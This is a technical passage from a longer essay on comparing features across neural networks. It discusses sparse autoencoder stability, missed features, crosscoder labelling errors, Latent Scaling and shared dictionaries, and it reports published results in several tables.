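The share of latents that reappear depends heavily on the kind of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds on the same GPT-2 layer, all with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of *k*.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
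|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this table, the SAEs that explain more variance tend to have fewer stable latents. A stricter cosine threshold lowers the stable share for every type. Dictionary size has no consistent effect. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

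More training data reduces the share of unstable features only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues found that this share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In this comparison, a latent has a counterpart if its encoder and decoder vectors both match the same latent in the other SAE. A strict match also requires both cosine similarities to exceed 0.7.

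| SAE type | Training tokens | Counterpart found | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The smaller SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains the same latents. A latent and its counterpart can also respond to different things. In one pair with low cosine similarities, the first latent fired on the word "average" and the second on mathematical formatting.

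The true agreement between independent SAEs may be lower than these figures. In two of the three example pairs the paper prints, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights.

The paper also proves that, under four conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will converge to the same latents as one trained on all of it. One is that every optimal dictionary contains the same features, though possibly in a different order. Gerasimov and colleagues' features in a plane show how this condition can fail, and more data would not fix that.

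### Subtracting the misses that SAEs cause

Since these misses also occur within a single network, they cannot count as differences between networks. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on network A and one on network B, and finds a match for 30% of A's latents. She then trains a second SAE on A with a new random seed, runs the same test between A's two SAEs, and finds matches for 42%. If false matches are negligible, she can estimate the shared fraction as 0.30/0.42, or 71%. If A's two SAEs had matched at 75% instead, the estimate would be 40%.

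She has to make the same-network comparison with the measure she used between networks, usually activation correlation, so she can't borrow a published rate based on decoder cosines. Her estimate is also more likely to be too low than too high. The 42% includes only the misses from training a new SAE, while a comparison between A and B can also fail because the networks compress their features differently. Training one dictionary jointly on both networks would avoid the mismatch between seeds, but it introduces other errors.

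Reappearance rates also help identify which failures to investigate. If a latent of A reappears in 95% of new SAEs trained on A, its absence from B's dictionary is worth investigating. If it reappears in only 5%, it will probably be missing from B's dictionary whether or not B has the feature. Training more SAEs on B helps most with the latents in between. If B has the feature and each run has an independent 50% chance of producing a matching latent, five SAEs have a 97% chance of producing at least one match. With a 5% chance per run, five SAEs have only a 23% chance.

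## Features the search does not cover

Training more SAEs on B helps only if each run has some chance of learning the feature. That chance can be close to zero even if B has the feature, because the dictionary is too small, the feature is not a single direction, its signal is weak, or the researcher looked at the wrong layer or text.

### Features the dictionary never learned

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents. To find latents for a concept, the researchers mentioned it in a prompt and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description picked out the concept. The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of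 streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how common it was. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of working latents. The largest SAE had only about 12 million working latents, because the other 65% never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

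This limits the sensitivity of any search through a dictionary. Suppose A and B both represent a borough that occurs at the break-even frequency, and a researcher trains SAEs of the same size on both. If A's dictionary includes the borough, and the two dictionaries pick up concepts independently, B's will include it half the time. The search's sensitivity is then at most 0.5, even if nothing else causes a miss.

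However, the model's ability to list the boroughs does not prove that it has a feature for each one. Templeton and colleagues point out that several broader latents can together specify a concept, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" do for New York City. Synthetic data avoids this ambiguity because researchers choose the features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on 100-dimensional activations generated from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature. When the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but a TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.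 When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each input, recovered only three features.

This test was hard because *k* ln(*n*/*k*), a quantity from compressed sensing, is about 100, as large as the number of dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that SAEs generally fail to recover every feature unless the features are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) used a different training algorithm on an easier problem, with three of 4,096 features active in 128 dimensions, and recovered nearly all the features. Low coverage is therefore not inevitable, but it is unclear which problem is more like a real language model.

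Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe a larger benchmark in *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features, some correlated or arranged in hierarchies, in 768 dimensions. They recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. At least three quarters of the benchmark's features therefore cannot have their own latent. The latents of the best SAE type detected their best-matching features with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the latents did not capture cleanly.

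In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar comparison on a real model, Gemma 2 9B, using probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even for kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. Probes that used a single SAE latent did much worse. A probe on about 20 latents could fit the training data but transferred less well to the new kinds of prompt. In a broader set of tests, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also found that probes on latents seldom beat ordinary ones (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025).

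A search for a "harmful intent" latent could thus fail even though a linear probe can easily read the information. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had missed a harmful intent feature or the model has no such single feature and the probe combines many others. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed about half the performance gap between single latents and the linear probe, so the SAE's training data was part of the problem.

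To find out whether the SAE caused a failed match, a researcher can train one probe on B's activations and another on the SAE's reconstruction of them. The probes need labels, which she can get by recording whether A's unit fires on each input. If only the first probe works, the SAE has discarded the information. If both work but no latent matches, the information is spread over several latents. In the DeepMind experiment, probes on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the new kinds of prompt, or 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned SAE, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so most of the information had survived.

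### Features with more than one dimension

Some features may need a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A two-dimensional feature for location, for example, might not be irreducible, because it could split into independent features for latitude and longitude.

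Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder vectors, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Days and months did the same in Mistral 7B. Intervention experiments suggested that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circles like these for calendar arithmetic, such as adding two days to Monday.

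Suppose a position θ on a circle adds the vector

$$\cos\theta \, u + \sin\theta \, v$$

to the activations, where *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions. With only a few latents, an SAE must combine two of them to reach most positions. The sparsity penalty favours having many latents instead, each covering one arc of the circle and firing alone. But nothing determines where the arcs begin. If all positions are equally common, turning every latent in the plane by the same angle changes neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty, so two training runs can cut the same circle at different points.

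Suppose the latents in two such dictionaries cover arcs of equal length and fire with constant strength, but the second dictionary's arcs are shifted by a fraction *t* of an arc. Each latent in the first dictionary then shares 1 − *t* of its inputs with one latent in the second and *t* with the next. If the feature is rare in the text as a whole, the latent's best correlation is about the larger of these two fractions, or about 0.50 when the shift is half an arc. For a random shift, the best correlation is below 0.7 in 40% of cases, and in those cases none of the latents on the circle match.

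Even a search over every direction in B's activation space could miss a shared feature. Suppose A has a latent for Tuesday, while B represents the days only as seven equally spaced points on a circle. On a sample in which every token names a day and all seven are equally common, the best weighted sum of B's neurons correlates with A's Tuesday latent at only 0.58. B still distinguishes Tuesday from the other days, because Tuesday scores 1 along the Tuesday direction and its neighbours score 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 would separate them.

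In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs divide curved structures like these, which they call manifolds. They trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Each manifold took far more latents to reconstruct than it had dimensions, and the latents' ranges partly overlapped. In the manifold for calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. In the manifold for days of the week, the regions that individual latents covered had different shapes in different types of SAE. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAE latents vary from run to run partly because SAEs can divide the same manifold in different ways.

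The days of the week may not be the best example of a continuous circle, however. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL and concluded that the weekdays behave like seven separate states. In Llama, mentioning a time of day moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. If nothing lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, it does not matter where in the gap two dictionaries place the boundary. They can still split or merge days differently, for instance if only one has a weekend latent. The argument about shifted arcs applies better to properties that vary continuously, perhaps colour or temperature.

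The remedy is to compare the whole plane. A researcher can take the two coordinates of A's circle and predict both from B's activations by linear regression, which would succeed exactly in the Tuesday example. To compare dictionaries, she first has to find the latents that belong together. In a small test by Bhalla and colleagues, with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, neither decoder cosine nor activation correlation recovered the groups. Latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and latents on different arcs rarely fire together. What worked better was an Ising model, which gives each pattern of active latents the probability

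$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if latent *i* is active and −1 if not, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires. A positive $J_{ij}$ means that two latents tend to fire together, and a negative one that they tend to exclude each other. Strong couplings of either sign can therefore reveal latents that belong to one manifold. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

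### Features that contribute little variance

How strongly a network represents a feature need not reflect how much it relies on that feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute several features and varied each feature's complexity, when the networks learned it and how common it was in the data. These properties barely affected each feature's role in the network's input-output behaviour but strongly affected how much of the representation it took up. Networks tended to represent simple features and those learned early more strongly.

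Their follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), reports that training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Two networks that compute the same features could therefore represent them with different strengths if they learned them in a different order. The paper also notes that networks can represent a non-linear feature in several ways that no linear transformation can map onto one another, which makes complex features even harder to match.

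Similarity scores for whole layers mostly reflect the strongest features. If features are uncorrelated and lie along perpendicular directions, linear CKA is

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \, \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the variances of feature *i* in A and B. Suppose an easy feature accounts for 90% of A's variance and a hard one for 10%. If B has only the easy feature, the score is 0.99, and the missing feature hardly shows. If B has both but in the opposite proportions, the score is 0.22, although the networks have exactly the same features.

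An SAE may not learn a latent for a weak feature. Suppose the feature has strength *c* when active and its direction is perpendicular to everything else. A latent with activation *z* leaves a squared error of (*c* − *z*)² and incurs a penalty of λ*z*. The total is lowest at *z* = *c* − λ/2, or at zero if *c* is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 in A gets a latent with activation 1.5, but the same feature at strength 0.4 in B gets none, however common it is. In a TopK SAE, only *k* latents can be active on each input, so stronger features may leave no place for a weak one.

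One check is to whiten both sets of activations before comparing them, so that every direction has the same variance. In the CKA example, whitening raises the score to 1 when B has both features and lowers it to 0.71 when B has only one. Whitening also amplifies directions that contain only noise, so it works poorly if there are many of these. A linear probe can also recover a weak signal if the noise along its direction is weaker still. Intervening along the probe's direction would then test whether B uses the feature.

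### Other layers, positions and inputs

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs only on the middle layer of their model, where they expected to find abstract features. Those SAEs would miss a feature that the network computes later, or uses and discards earlier. Networks can also store information on particular tokens within a layer. Smith and colleagues got their most reliable probes for harmful intent at layer 20. Reading only the token that marks the end of the user's turn worked about as well as taking the maximum over all tokens. They think the model collects information about the whole prompt at that token.

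Suppose A's unit fires on the word that reveals the harmful intent, while B's fires at the end of the prompt. Their correlation over individual tokens would be close to zero even if both fired on the same prompts. A researcher can detect the match by correlating the units' maximum activations on each prompt and repeating the comparison at every layer.

A test can also fail because the text hardly ever activates the feature. If a feature is active once in 100,000 tokens, a sample of one million tokens contains only

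$$10^6 \times 10^{-5} = 10$$

expected activations. The correlation then depends almost entirely on those ten tokens and the few others on which B's unit fires. Suppose units in A and B fire equally often and 80% of each unit's activations coincide with the other's, so their true correlation is about 0.80. In a sample of this size, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.10 and falls below a threshold of 0.7 roughly one time in six. The textbook formula for normally distributed data would give a standard error of about 0.0004, because it treats all one million tokens as informative. The ten activations may also come from a single document, which makes the estimate even less reliable.

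Collecting more ordinary text makes the estimate more precise but does not fix a second problem. Like the interference in superposition, slight background noise can keep the correlation low for a rare feature that is easy to detect. Suppose A's unit equals 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and B's is the same except for noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The correlation then depends on how common the feature is in the sample:

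| Share of tokens with the feature | Correlation between the two units |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.995 |

Templeton and colleagues may also have counted some rare latents as dead. They counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, but a latent that fires on one token in 12 million, independently of other tokens, has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample that size.

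A researcher should therefore count how often A's unit fires on the test text and, if the number is small, add passages that activate it. This can raise the false-match rate, because any unit in B that responds to something else these passages have in common will also correlate with A's unit. She can guard against this by adding passages that differ only in the feature. Gupta and colleagues built such a set for weekdays. They took 16-token excerpts ending in the name of a day and made six copies of each, one for each of the other days.

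## Joint dictionaries that label features as belonging to one model

A crosscoder avoids the mismatch between separately trained SAEs by learning one sparse dictionary for two models at once. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and most published work uses it to compare a language model with a fine-tuned version of itself.

Each latent in a crosscoder has a decoder vector in both models, A and B, so researchers don't need to search for a matching feature. But if a latent's decoder vector in B is close to zero, they usually conclude that the feature belongs to A alone. As with any failed match, that conclusion can be wrong.

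### From decoder norms to labels

Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activation vectors $h^A$ and $h^B$ at a chosen layer. One encoder reads both vectors and produces a single list of latent activations, from which two decoders rebuild the two models' activations:

$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j^A \cdot h^A + e_j^B \cdot h^B + b_j), \qquad \hat{h}^A = \sum_j z_j d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_j z_j d_j^B + b^B$$

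The original version adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction errors, weighted by λ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^A - \hat{h}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert h^B - \hat{h}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \left( \lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert \right)$$

The lengths of the decoder vectors are free to vary, and the relative decoder norm compares them:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^A \rVert - \lVert d_j^B \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^A \rVert, \lVert d_j^B \rVert)}\right)$$

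Δ compares the lengths of a latent's vectors in models A and B, $d^A$ and $d^B$. It is 1 if only A uses the latent, 0 if only B does, and 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, label a latent shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, exclusive to A if it is at least 0.9, and exclusive to B if it is at most 0.1. When A's vector is the longer one, Δ equals 1 − ‖$d^B$‖/(2‖$d^A$‖), so a latent labeled exclusive to A can still have a vector in B up to a fifth as long as A's.

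### Two ways the L1 penalty makes a shared latent look exclusive

Minder and colleagues call the first problem complete shrinkage. It arises when both models represent a feature but B represents it more weakly. Suppose the feature has strength 2 in A and 0.7 in B, and λ is 1. The penalty lowers each model's reconstructed strength by λ/2, as it does for weak features in a single SAE, leaving 1.5 in A and 0.2 in B. The true strengths would give Δ = 0.83, which is outside the exclusive range, but the shrunken strengths give 0.93, which is inside it. If the feature's strength in B were 0.5 or less, B's decoder vector for it would shrink to zero. B's activations would still contain the feature, but it would become part of the reconstruction error.

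This happens because the penalty adds the two norms. An ordinary SAE trained on the concatenated activation vectors would instead penalise $\sqrt{\lVert d^A \rVert^2 + \lVert d^B \rVert^2}$, which pushes the shorter vector towards zero less strongly as that vector shrinks. When the norms are added, the push stays equally strong all the way to zero. This helps the crosscoder separate exclusive latents from shared ones, but it also removes weak shared components.

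The second problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when both models represent a feature equally strongly. Suppose one shared latent has activation *z* and the decoder vectors $d^A$ and $d^B$. Replace it with two latents that both have activation *z*, one with the vectors $d^A$ and zero, the other with zero and $d^B$. The reconstructions are identical, and so is the penalty:

$$z\left(\lVert d^A \rVert + \lVert d^B \rVert\right) = z\lVert d^A \rVert + z\lVert d^B \rVert$$

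The L1 loss does not favor the shared latent over the two exclusive ones. Exclusive latents can even be the better choice if the feature activates on overlapping but different inputs in the two models. An accurate description would then need three latents: one for the inputs that activate the feature in both models, one for A's additional inputs and one for B's. Two exclusive latents achieve the same loss and leave a dictionary entry free for something else.

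Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in an L1 crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In 109 pairs of latents, one was labelled exclusive to the chat model and the other exclusive to the base model, but their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs fired on largely the same inputs, as decoupling predicts. About 60% fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the models share a direction but use it differently.

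### Latent Scaling

To check an exclusive label, Minder and colleagues take A's decoder vector for the latent and ask how much of it they can find in B's activations. Their method, Latent Scaling, finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits those activations:

$$\beta_j^B = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^A - h^B(x_i) \rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^B}{\beta_j^A}$$

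They compute $\beta_j^A$ in the same way from A's own activations. A ratio ν near 0 means B's activations contain little of A's direction when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means they contain about as much as A's do. Intermediate values are ambiguous. If the feature is either on or off, β is its strength multiplied by the fraction of the latent's active inputs on which it is present. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that B has the feature at half strength on all of those inputs or at full strength on half of them.

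Applying the same calculation separately to the reconstruction errors and the reconstructions shows why a label is wrong. After complete shrinkage, B's other latents fail to reconstruct the feature, so it remains in the error and the error ratio is high. In the example with strengths of 2 and 0.7, it would be 0.35. After decoupling, other latents reconstruct the feature in B, so the reconstruction ratio is high. Minder and colleagues count a latent as specific to the chat model if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

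However, Latent Scaling tests for the feature only along A's direction. If B represented the same feature along a perpendicular direction, the ratio would be about zero and the test would miss the false label. This matters less when A was fine-tuned from B, since the two models probably still share most of their directions. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 90% of the latents labelled shared had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models' decoder vectors.

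### How many exclusive labels were wrong

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues propose replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK's limit on the number of active latents. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak decoder vector towards zero. Under the limit, splitting one shared latent into two exclusive ones uses two of the allowed active latents instead of one.

They trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of the two Gemma models, then repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. Each Gemma crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The table shows how many latents each crosscoder labelled exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and what share of these labels were identified as false using Latent Scaling with a cut-off of 0.6 for ν.

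| Models compared | L1 labels | False | BatchTopK labels | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and a further-trained version | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

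The L1 crosscoder could produce these error rates by mislabelling only a small share of the shared latents. For the first Gemma pair, if the 53,569 latents it labelled shared really are shared, and the 2,132 false exclusive labels also belong to shared latents, it mislabelled only about 4% of the shared latents. But fine-tuning adds few features, so even a small percentage of the shared latents outnumbers the truly exclusive ones. In the terms used earlier, a test with a sensitivity of 96% can still be wrong about two thirds of the features it reports as unshared.

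The BatchTopK labels are far more reliable, but they miss some latents that look specific to the chat model. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, Minder and colleagues found 301 with both ratios below 0.2. Only 134 latents had an exclusive label, so at least 167 of the 301 did not. In the medical comparison, 13 latents met the same condition, although none had an exclusive label. Only 13 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 exclusive latents for Gemma had ratios that low.

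Both the criterion and the error rates came from Latent Scaling, so Minder and colleagues also tested the labels another way. They added chosen latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output and the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents in half by Δ. Over the second to tenth tokens of the response, adding the half with the higher Δ reduced the divergence by 50%, and adding the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a high Δ reduced the divergence no more than those with a low Δ, but ranking the latents by Latent Scaling did identify the influential ones.

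Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct brought the two models' outputs slightly closer together than the part it did reconstruct. A feature that distinguishes the two models may therefore have no latent, and so no label.

### An objective that favours shared latents

BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that would reduce the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive latent that would reduce it by 1.0 in one model. If only one more latent can be active, BatchTopK selects the shared one because its total benefit is 1.2, even though the exclusive one would reduce its own model's loss more. They tried choosing the active latents separately for each model, which produced more exclusive labels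 but also more decoupling, and did not increase the number of latents that passed Latent Scaling.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, consider this bias a major obstacle to finding differences. They divide the dictionary of their dedicated-feature crosscoder into three parts before training. One part can read from and reconstruct only A, another only B, and the third both. A latent reserved for A has no decoder vector in B, so it does not compete with latents that help reconstruct both models.

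They tested the design on synthetic activations built from 2,048 known concepts in 256 dimensions. Each model had 51 concepts that the other lacked. To imitate a different architecture, they passed model B's concept vectors through a random linear map and shifted them. The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated latents.

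It also generally produced more false exclusive labels. Some of the wrongly labelled latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. This happens partly because the researcher fixes the number of exclusive latents in advance. In their main experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 6,554 of 131,072 latents for each model. If A had only 500 features that B lacked, and each took up one latent, more than 90% of A's reserved latents would have to represent something else or remain unused. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept these errors because they see the method as a way to find candidates for further checks, for which missing a difference is worse than flagging a false one.

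### Checking differences between architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken applied their design to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. These models split text into tokens differently. For example, one may keep "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers therefore matched stretches of text instead of individual tokens, and compared the activations at the end of each stretch.

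The researchers tested whether the shared part of the dictionary really connected the models. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found by a separate method, and used the shared latents to translate it into a direction for Qwen. Adding the translated direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic too. This positive control involves a broad trait and does not measure how often the dictionary misses narrower shared features.

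Latent Scaling cannot check the exclusive labels here, because a direction in Llama has no fixed meaning in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They added the original vector to the first model's activations and the translated vector to the second's, then had another language model rate how similar the effects were. If the effects were completely different, the latent got the maximum exclusivity score of 5.

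After removing latents that were inactive, were hard to interpret or had no clear effect, they compared the dedicated latents with each model's 500 most one-sided latents from an ordinary crosscoder. The dedicated latents scored 5 more often and 1 less often than the ordinary ones. Latents labelled shared scored nearly the same in both designs.

The latents with the maximum score included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Adding either direction to its own model strongly changed that model's answers to 30 prompts, while adding the translated direction to the other model had almost no effect. The Qwen latent appeared in all five runs, which differed in random seed or in the number of dedicated latents. The Llama latent appeared in four runs, and some narrower latents about Chinese politics appeared in only two or three.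 Most latents labelled exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that these labels concern representations. Llama may well have learned what alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is, but they claim that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's direction. Even this claim goes somewhat beyond the test, because a high score shows only that one fitted map did not produce a direction with a similar effect. The map minimises the average error over all activations, so it may translate a weak or rare feature badly even if B has a good counterpart. A more direct test would be to train a probe on Llama's activations to predict when Qwen's latent fires.

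### When "shared" and "exclusive" depend on the dictionary

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares two independently trained five-layer models. One is a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, and the other is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. An ordinary crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the ordinary crosscoder overestimates what the models share.

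The cosine does not establish this, since independently trained networks can represent a shared feature along unrelated directions. A better check would be whether each model's activations alone can predict when the latent fires.

Chaudhari and colleagues switched to a crosscoder in which some latents must use the same decoder vector in both models. This guarantees a cosine of 1 for those latents but assumes that the models have directions in common. They counted 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. Some latents that were not required to use the same vector also counted as shared, although their two vectors pointed in almost opposite directions.

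The counts also depend on lenient cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 for Δ, under which a latent can count as exclusive to one model even if its vector in the other model is 60% as long. Minder and colleagues saw a clear peak for each label in their L1 crosscoder, but Chaudhari and colleagues saw no such separation, so moving the cut-offs could change the result considerably. A difference in overall activation size between the models could also change it considerably. For Gemma, Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's larger activations shifted the whole distribution of Δ towards the chat model.

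Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, instead trained a dictionary to be shared by four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. During training, the active latents are determined either by all four models, weighted equally, or by one model picked at random. The loss also rewards reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' latent activations.

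To measure how many models use a latent, Ognev and colleagues let each model choose latents alone and count the tokens $n_m$ on which model *m* selects the latent. They then calculate

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_m n_m\right)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}$$

which is 4 when all four models select it equally often and 1 when only one model does. If one model selected it on 100 tokens and the others on 10 each, the value would be 1.6. Most SharedSAE latents served all four models almost equally. In the baselines, which included separately trained SAEs with matched latents and two earlier joint dictionaries, use was much more one-sided.

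All these dictionaries described the same four models, so the difference between them must come from the dictionaries. In one of the earlier joint designs, Gemma on its own used only about a quarter of the latents, while the other models used most. Gemma uses most latents in SharedSAE, which is hard to explain if the latents it left unused in the earlier design are features it lacks. SharedSAE explained 80% of the variance in the four models on average, compared with 83% for a separate SAE on each. An ordinary crosscoder explained 68% to 69% in three of the models but only 23% in Gemma, too little to support any claim about what Gemma lacks.

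However, SharedSAE's training rewards balanced use, so balance alone is weak evidence that the features are shared. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly encourages two of their three criteria, that the same latents activate across models and that their activations are correlated. They did not train for the third, that a latent means the same thing in every model, but descriptions written for a latent in one model often fitted it in the others. The latents' effects on outputs agreed only moderately across models. SharedSAE could also miss features that only one model has, since a latent that helps just one model does little to reduce the loss.

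### What an exclusive label shows after these checks

The strongest case for a feature belonging to one model is a latent that a BatchTopK crosscoder labels exclusive to the fine-tuned model, with both scaling ratios near zero. Shrinkage and decoupling are then unlikely to explain the label. The label shows that, on the text and at the layer tested, the base model's activations contain little of the fine-tuned model's direction when the latent fires. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a matching neuron or latent, because it comes from measuring the base model's activations directly. But it rules out only that direction, so a linear probe might still detect the property in the base model using a different one.

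It also does not show that fine-tuning created the feature. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that the model now activates on different inputs. Suppose the base model represents "this request is harmful" when it reads forum posts about crime, and the chat model also represents it at the end of a user's message. A latent that fires only at the end of the message could pass every check, even though both models have the feature. A researcher would test this by checking whether the chat model's direction appears in the base model on other inputs, such as the forum posts.

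For independently trained models, an exclusive label is weaker evidence that a feature is not shared. A high exclusivity score also shows that one linear translation failed to reproduce the latent's effect, but it is unknown how often this happens for features that the models do share. Researchers could estimate that rate by scoring latents for properties that both models are known to represent.

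## How far the search can be widened before a match means nothing

A defender of universality can now explain any failed match. The feature may be rotated or stored in superposition in B, split by the SAE, or located in another layer. All of these happen in real networks. But if there is always another explanation to try, universality is unfalsifiable.

Each explanation for a failed match calls for a wider search, which counts less direct relations between the two networks as matches. If the search can be widened without limit, a match is no longer evidence that the feature is shared, because a wide enough search will find a match for any feature.

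### From strict maps to loose ones

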